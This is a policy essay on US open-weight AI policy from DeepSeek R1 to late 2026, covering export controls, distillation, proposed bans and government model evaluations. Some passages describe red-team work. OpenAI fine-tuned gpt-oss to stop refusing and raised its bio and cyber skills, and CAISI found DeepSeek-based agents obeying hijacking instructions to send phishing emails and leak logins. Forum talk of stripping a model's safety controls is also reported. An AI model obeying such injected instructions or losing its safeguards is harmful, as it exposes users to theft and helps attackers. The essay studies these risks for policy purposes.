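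The cost of R1 caused much of the alarm. DeepSeek's figure of $5.5 million covered only the training of V3, the language model R1 was built on, and left out the chips, the data center and the staff. Ball pointed out that nobody outside DeepSeek knew what R1 itself had cost. Brooks later noted that critics, including Anthropic, believed DeepSeek had far more chips than it admitted and had spent far more in total.

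DeepSeek also had good hardware. Nvidia had designed the A800 and H800 chips to fall just within the limits the US set in 2022, and they performed almost as well as the chips American companies used. DeepSeek bought many of them. The government closed the loophole in 2023, so R1 shows what a Chinese company could do with chips from before the change, but provides little evidence about the effect of the tighter rules.

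Ball mainly argued that the controls were never likely to stop one Chinese company from building one good model. He saw them as denying China "an AI computing ecosystem". A country gets economic and military value from AI by running it for millions of people, which requires chips long after training ends. An essay on DeepSeek in Just Security likewise argues that cheaper models make large amounts of computing power more valuable.

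This is a good reason to keep the controls, but the government gave a different one. BIS said its 2022 controls were meant to keep foreign military and intelligence services from developing advanced AI at all, and that even small numbers of advanced chips mattered. By that standard, R1 was evidence of at least a partial failure of the controls. Open weights also weaken Ball's argument outside China. A company in Brazil or Kenya that downloads R1 runs it on its own chips, so a shortage of chips in China does little to slow the spread of Chinese models abroad.

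### Distillation, and the evidence from 2026

Ball gave distillation as another reason why chip controls could not hold back a single model. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model learns more than it would have from the stronger model's original data, and the process is much cheaper than training a large model. DeepSeek's V3 often identified itself as an OpenAI model, so Ball thought it very likely that DeepSeek had trained it on OpenAI's outputs. This evidence is suggestive but not proof, since V3 could have learned to identify itself that way from ChatGPT text on the web.

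Distillation matters to the dispute over open weights because others can copy much of a model's capability even when its developer keeps the weights secret, as OpenAI did. Just Security had noticed the same thing in November 2024, when Alibaba's Qwen was telling users that it was Claude, Anthropic's closed model.

The US government has since adopted Ball's suspicion. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed US official calls distillation Washington's main explanation for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers describe it as one factor among several.

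Ball's forecast about chips is harder to judge. He thought the American lead "could widen yet again" as Nvidia's new Blackwell chips reached data centers. In late 2026 the best Chinese open models are still only some months behind the best American closed ones, so the lead has not obviously widened. But distillation may be hiding the effect of the chip controls, because a company that trains its models on a rival's outputs needs fewer chips. Testing his larger claim about deployment would require figures on how many people Chinese companies can serve, and how well, which model rankings don't provide.

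### The shortage of American open models

Ball thought R1 had exposed a different weakness. DeepSeek and Alibaba were giving away good models, while Meta was the only American company that released leading models this way, and it was derided in Washington as often as it was applauded. Some businesses and government offices can't send their data to an outside service, so a closed model is of little use to them. Ball also expected whichever country supplied open models to gain long-term influence abroad. But he found the prospect of a patchwork of state AI laws "even more troubling".

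He accepted the risk of misuse, but did not think o1 or R1 was capable of anything truly dangerous, such as a large cyberattack that runs by itself. "Until and unless those capabilities manifest themselves," he wrote, "the benefits of open-weight models outweigh their risks."

NTIA had reached much the same position six months earlier, and in both versions the evidence may come too late. R1 came about four months after OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, which gave a first measure of NTIA's "policymaking runway" between closed and open models. The Foundation for American Innovation had noted that o1 was the first model OpenAI rated a "medium" risk for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Ball had a more dangerous level in mind, but anyone waiting for that level would have had very little time to act. DeepSeek, the company that closed the gap, was also outside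 American control.

### Senator Hawley's bill

Josh Hawley, who had co-signed the 2023 letter to Meta, introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act on January 29, nine days after R1 came out. Gupta and Reddie (2025) criticized the bill in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, published in Lawfare on February 10. Both worked at the University of California, Berkeley, and Ritwik Gupta also advised the FBI on AI.

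By their account, the bill would have banned:

- importing AI technology or intellectual property developed in China;
- exporting AI technology or intellectual property to China;
- joint AI research with Chinese "entities of concern", a group that includes every university and company organized under Chinese law;
- holding an interest in Chinese entities that do AI research.

Its definition of AI was so broad that Gupta and Reddie thought it covered all software.

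Of the provisions in Hawley's bill, the export clause would have affected open weights most directly. As Gupta and Reddie read it, an American researcher who posted code or a model publicly would have exported it as soon as a Chinese entity of concern downloaded it. A large company might be able to screen who downloads its work, but a start-up or a university laboratory probably couldn't. McCaul's ENFORCE Act would have let the government require licenses, whereas Hawley's bill would have imposed the ban itself. Gupta and Reddie add that Hawley's bill would have overturned the long-standing exemption of fundamental research from export controls.

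For the import clause, they counted the lines of code that selected Chinese, American and European organizations added to or removed from major AI projects each day. They doubt that anyone could remove the Chinese contributions, because companies and agencies still struggle to trace where their software comes from. Chinese engineers contribute to PyTorch, the most popular library for building neural networks, and to vLLM, which makes language models run efficiently. A Chinese group created and mostly maintains two image-recognition libraries that American companies use heavily.

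They also warn that separation can strengthen China. Huawei's Ascend chips work best with MindSpore, a Chinese rival to PyTorch. By their count, MindSpore's code was changing about as fast as PyTorch's. If the same engineers had worked on PyTorch, everyone's hardware might have benefited.

The counts show that the projects are joint work, but not how much American companies would lose without the Chinese contributions, because a thousand changed lines may be vital or trivial. Gupta and Reddie misread another of their figures. They report that 19 percent of American AI papers have a Chinese co-author and 10 percent of Chinese papers have an American one, and infer that Americans seek out Chinese partners more often than the reverse. But every joint paper counts toward both percentages, which differ because China publishes nearly twice as many papers in their data. The percentages don't measure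 who approached whom. They do support Gupta and Reddie's broader point, since a ban on joint work would affect a larger share of American research than of Chinese research.

### DeepSeek and Chinese hackers

The import clause would also have conflicted with some practical security advice. In *DeepSeek Is a Win for Chinese Hackers*, a newsletter item Lawfare published on February 7, 2025, Tom Uren considered what other governments should do about DeepSeek. Italy had just banned the company from operating there, and Australia had banned it from government devices. Because Chinese law requires companies to assist the intelligence services, Uren thought it obvious that nobody should send large amounts of data to DeepSeek's servers. He recommended running the open version on local servers instead, but by Brooks's account, Hawley's bill would have made downloading the model a crime.

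Uren found no evidence that DeepSeek was a direct tool of the Chinese state. He expected a more mundane problem, that hackers would use its models to work faster. Every technique Cisco had used to trick R1 into harmful behavior had worked. Google had reported that more than 20 China-backed groups were using Gemini, its closed model, for tasks such as studying targets, looking for software flaws and translating. Those groups could switch to a capable Chinese model, and Google would no longer see what they were doing. Uren did not expect this to be a "game changer".

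He is right about the lost visibility, but it has little to do with open weights. Google would also lose sight of the hackers if they moved to a closed service in China, and American limits on American open models would not have kept them on Gemini.

Running R1 on local servers keeps users' data under their control but doesn't remove the model's faults. In November 2025, Uren (2025) reported in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* that research by the security company CrowdStrike had found that R1 wrote less secure code when a request mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party.

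### Restriction as a last resort

Brooks raised the same concern on the podcast, which Lawfare published in May 2025. He imagined the default search tool outside the US and Europe running on a Chinese model that won't discuss Taiwan and may have hidden vulnerabilities. He thought the worst response would be for American companies to stop releasing capable open models, because China would fill the gap.

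Kevin Frazier, the host, asked what he would say to Senator Hawley if Hawley accepted all this but still feared biological weapons. That older fear persisted. Lawfare's *Latest in Cybersecurity & Tech* lists an essay from around then, *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?*, which treats Anthropic's Claude 4, a closed model, as a warning sign.

Brooks answered that governments should restrict models only as a last resort. First they could require developers to be more open about how they build models, and regulate the companies and platforms that deploy them. They should also find out where existing law falls short. He cited a British exercise in which nearly all the regulators said they already had the powers and resources to handle AI risks in their fields. He argued that governments should build up society's defenses on the assumption that capable open models will exist. They also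 need a body that watches for new dangers, or legislators will keep rushing out bills after each surprising release. The US AI Safety Institute was doing that job, but its future was uncertain. Brooks worried that officials might tighten controls on models while losing the ability to tell whether the controls were necessary.

When OpenAI announced at the end of March that it would release an open-weight model, he welcomed its promise to test the model first, especially if the tests covered the worst that someone could do by modifying it. But he suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted open models only "so long as it's slow or small", meaning well behind the best closed models or too weak to matter. He called this the "poor cousin theory" of open source. It puts off hard questions, such as which risks are acceptable, who decides, and what a developer must do before release. It also keeps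 the most useful technology behind a few companies' paywalls.

The second complaint is weaker than the first. Brooks said that 99 percent of the businesses and people who use AI don't need the very best model, so one that lags by a few months might give them most of what they want. A lag would also give his monitoring body the lead time that NTIA was counting on. If American companies openly released their best models without a lag, the government would have to do all its testing before release, and Brooks did not say who could block a model that failed.

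## The AI Action Plan's support for open models and what followed

On July 23, 2025, Donald Trump launched *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, a national strategy with a short section headed "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI". Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) treated this as a surprise. According to Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025), some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge the US shared.

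AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces the White House's reasons for supporting open models. Start-ups can build on an open model without depending on a closed provider. Businesses and government offices can use one on sensitive data that they can't send to a vendor. Academics need a model's weights and training data for rigorous experiments. Open models could also become the world's standard in some areas of business and research, which gives them "geostrategic value", so America needs leading ones "founded on American values".

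The geostrategic argument is missing a step. A foreign company that has downloaded an American model can keep running it whatever Washington does, so the model gives the US government little leverage. The US probably gains indirectly, as engineers abroad get used to American tools and fewer products carry Chinese censorship. The problem with the point about academics is that open-weight models rarely come with their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none includes the description of its training data that the open-source definition requires.

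The White House left the decision on whether and how to release a model "fundamentally up to the developer". The government's job was to create a supportive environment, through five actions:

- Improve the market for computing power. Start-ups and academics often can't afford the long contracts that the biggest cloud companies want. The government would help industry develop spot and forward markets, in which people buy computing for immediate use or fix a price for later, as they do with commodities.
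- Work with technology companies to give researchers more computing, models, data and software through the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a National Science Foundation program.
- Prepare that program to run permanently and serve more researchers.
- Publish a new national plan to guide federal spending on AI research.
- Have NTIA bring interested parties together to get small and medium-sized businesses using open models.

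Only the last of these is specifically about open models. The other four would help people train or study closed models just as much, and none of the five pays anyone to publish weights.

Like NTIA a year earlier, the White House proposed no restrictions on open models. But its section on them lists only benefits and gives no condition under which the government might overrule a developer. NTIA, which had weighed risks against benefits and left open the possibility of restrictions, now had the job of promoting adoption. Elsewhere, the plan calls for more government testing of AI models but does not connect the tests to decisions about release.

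Chatham House names David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, as a co-author of the plan. Dean Ball was also on the White House staff by then. The points about sensitive data and influence abroad appear in his January essay on DeepSeek, though the overlap doesn't show how much of the plan he wrote.

### Lawfare's guests react

Within hours of the plan's release, Frazier, Egan and colleagues (2025) recorded their reactions for *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from Lawfare and the University of Texas. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, the most pleased of the group, found the support for open source "very gratifying" and said it had not been a foregone conclusion. Kevin Frazier, the host, recalled older fears that open models would give everything to China or produce bioweapons overnight. He asked Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security whether the change was all a reaction to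 DeepSeek.

Egan didn't really answer. She praised the plan for balancing innovation against risk, and said even its section on open source mentions the need to protect as well as disseminate. That section contains no such language. Her main concern was theft. She said private companies hold weights that represent billions of dollars of research and computing, and that these weights "are stealable". Jessica Brandt, of the Council on Foreign Relations, thought export controls would be of little use if China could simply take a trained American model.

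Both were talking about closed models, but China doesn't have to steal an open one. Guarding some weights and giving others away makes sense only if the ones given away are less valuable. That is close to the "poor cousin theory" that Ben Brooks had complained about in May.

Brandt also asked what would happen when a test showed that a model had crossed a danger threshold. Companies had promised to pause deployment if they lacked sufficient safeguards, but nobody had agreed on what was sufficient or who would decide. She guessed that a model able to cause harm at scale might be 18 to 24 months away. Her question is more urgent for open-weight models because nobody can withdraw the weights after release.

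Tim Fist, of the Institute for Progress, said that recommendations without a mandatory deadline for a particular agency were "very unlikely" to be carried out. He did not discuss open models directly, but his point applies to all five actions. He also noted that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was to do much of the testing, had about 20 people and a very small budget. CAISI is the renamed AI Safety Institute, whose future had worried Brooks.

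On August 21, Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues (2025) devoted an episode of *Scaling Laws* to open models, with guests Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute and Nathan Lambert, who worked on training models at the Allen Institute for AI. The episode notes describe a "swift" pivot to open source after early concerns that the security risks outweighed the benefits. That month Lambert also spoke with Wright (2025) about the ATOM Project, his campaign for American open models. When Lambert interviewed Ball in March 2026, they discussed, among other things, how to fund open models, which the plan had not addressed.

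### OpenAI attacks its own model

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, on August 5, 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it, because an attacker can change an open-weight model. Developers of earlier open models had often reported how reliably the finished model refused harmful requests, which the team thought missed the real danger.

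They imagined an attacker with machine-learning skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They first trained a version to stop refusing requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without reducing its ability. They then trained versions to do as well as possible at biology and at cybersecurity, and compared them with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with three Chinese open models.

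In biology, the modified model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On four outside tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it averaged about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with web access. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The cybersecurity training barely helped, and the model still scored below o3. None of the models tested could complete a simulated network attack without hints.

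OpenAI rates a model's biology capability as "High" if the model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the modified model did not reach High in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as the released gpt-oss.

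This is much better evidence than NTIA had in 2024. It measures marginal risk on a real model before release and, as Brooks had wanted, what an attacker could turn the model into. But OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests and had an interest in the result. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools fairly simple, so a determined attacker might do better. On the other hand, they did not fine-tune the Chinese models, so the worst case for those models is probably higher than the scores suggest. That would make the risk added by gpt-oss smaller.

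OpenAI had also tried a safeguard that might be harder to undo through fine-tuning. It cut several sets of biology-related training data by about half, but gpt-oss was still about as good at biology as o4-mini, a similar closed model trained without that cut.

Wallace and colleagues also give a warning that applies to NTIA's whole method. A series of open releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any one of them adding much risk, because officials judge each release against existing technology, which includes the earlier releases. Wallace and colleagues therefore want developers to consider absolute risk too. They think it possible that even small open models will reach High if progress continues at a similar pace.

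The release did not give America the world's leading open model. On an index of general ability from the research group Epoch AI, gpt-oss-120b scores about 141, while a Qwen model that Alibaba had released in July scores 146. GPT-5, a closed model that OpenAI released two days after gpt-oss, scores 150. The margins of error are wide, but the scores fit Brooks's suspicion that OpenAI would accept open models as long as they were "slow or small".

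### The government tests DeepSeek

In the plan, the White House had told CAISI to study Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. On September 30, 2025, CAISI published a broader evaluation, which NIST summarized in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. It compared three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 public and private benchmarks.

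| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Software engineering and cyber tasks | The best American model solved over 20 percent more than DeepSeek's best, V3.1 |
| Cost | One American model cost 35 percent less on average than V3.1 for similar performance |
| Agents obeying malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task | Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to obey |
| Overtly malicious requests, using a common trick to get past safeguards | R1-0528 responded to 94 percent, the American models to 8 percent |
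| Inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took the results as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". They don't quite show that. Only one of the four American models, gpt-oss, had open weights, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of a model being Chinese from the effects of its being open.

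The 94 percent figure also matters less to fears about bioweapons than it seems to, because someone who has the weights doesn't need a jailbreak. They can train the refusals away, as OpenAI did with its own model. The figure matters more to a company building a public chatbot. The result about agents is the most useful because the victim is an honest user. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away login details.

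Even so, downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000 percent since January. This growth supports the AI Action Plan's geostrategic argument better than anything in the plan itself.

### How far behind open models are in 2026

NTIA had hoped that the lag between closed and open models would give officials time to act. The lag in general ability is still short. Epoch AI put it at around three months in October 2025 and at an average of four months between January and May 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open models took to match closed models' scores. On December 3, 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

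The lag in cybersecurity seems to be somewhat longer. The UK's AI Security Institute tested two Chinese open models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. On 70 short tasks, the better one, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four months earlier. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3. The two studies used different tests, so the lag has not necessarily grown since July.

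AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before similar abilities spread without safeguards. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that the institute had seen, though it cautioned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would make similar jumps. But open models are already useful to attackers. A report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update.

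### The order against Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, the US government used export controls to limit access to an AI model for the first time, and the models it restricted were closed. Rozenshtein (2026) explained in Lawfare's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models for everyone. David Sacks said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could produce a cyber weapon. Anthropic said the method revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

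Rozenshtein thought the legal basis plausible but uncertain. Export law applies most clearly to model weights, but Anthropic's weights stay on its servers when customers use its models. It is far from clear that such remote use counts as an export. Tech Policy Press similarly argued that access to a capability crosses the border, not the technology itself. The government had therefore cut off foreigners' access to models whose weights they could not download, while the usual exemption for published technology still let them download open weights.

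In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, published by Lawfare on July 1, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argued that the order had helped China by showing foreign governments and businesses that they could lose access to American AI overnight. The obvious alternative was a model they could run themselves, and the best of those were Chinese. The day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a license that lets any company run it on its own hardware. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. On OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, Chinese open models had grown from less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026.

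The incentive Graylin and Rosenwasser describe is real, and R Street's *Model Panic*, which counts 18 days of worldwide shutdown, makes the same case. The two writers' evidence that the order led users to switch models is weaker. Z.ai can't have trained GLM-5.2 overnight, so the order can have affected only when the model was released and how it was marketed. Graylin and Rosenwasser published the OpenRouter figures less than three weeks after the order, so nearly all of the rise must have come before it. Monthly figures for the rest of 2026 would be a better test. According to another June essay in Lawfare, open models were "somewhat likely" to match Mythos 5 within a year or two, which would make the order a short delay at best.

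### Bans on Chinese models, and China's own limits

By July, some US officials were considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open models, according to press reports that Anthropic cited. Anthropic opposed a ban. It accepted that open weights may carry more risk, but argued that a ban would affect legitimate businesses rather than likely attackers. It wanted mandatory tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and conceded that these would work only if China took part. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban and decided against it.

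The government's own testing still had a large gap. In August, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that the White House's new voluntary framework reviewed certain closed models for cyber risk but apparently did not yet cover open ones. Open models do help defenders. Hugging Face, which hosts them for download, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a break-in. But R Street found that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how to remove the same model's safety controls.

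R Street reports that Beijing appears to be considering limits on overseas access to its most advanced models. Such limits would undercut the argument, common since DeepSeek, that China will fill any gap left by American restrictions. But R Street concludes that if both governments restrict their best models, the world will need American open models even more.
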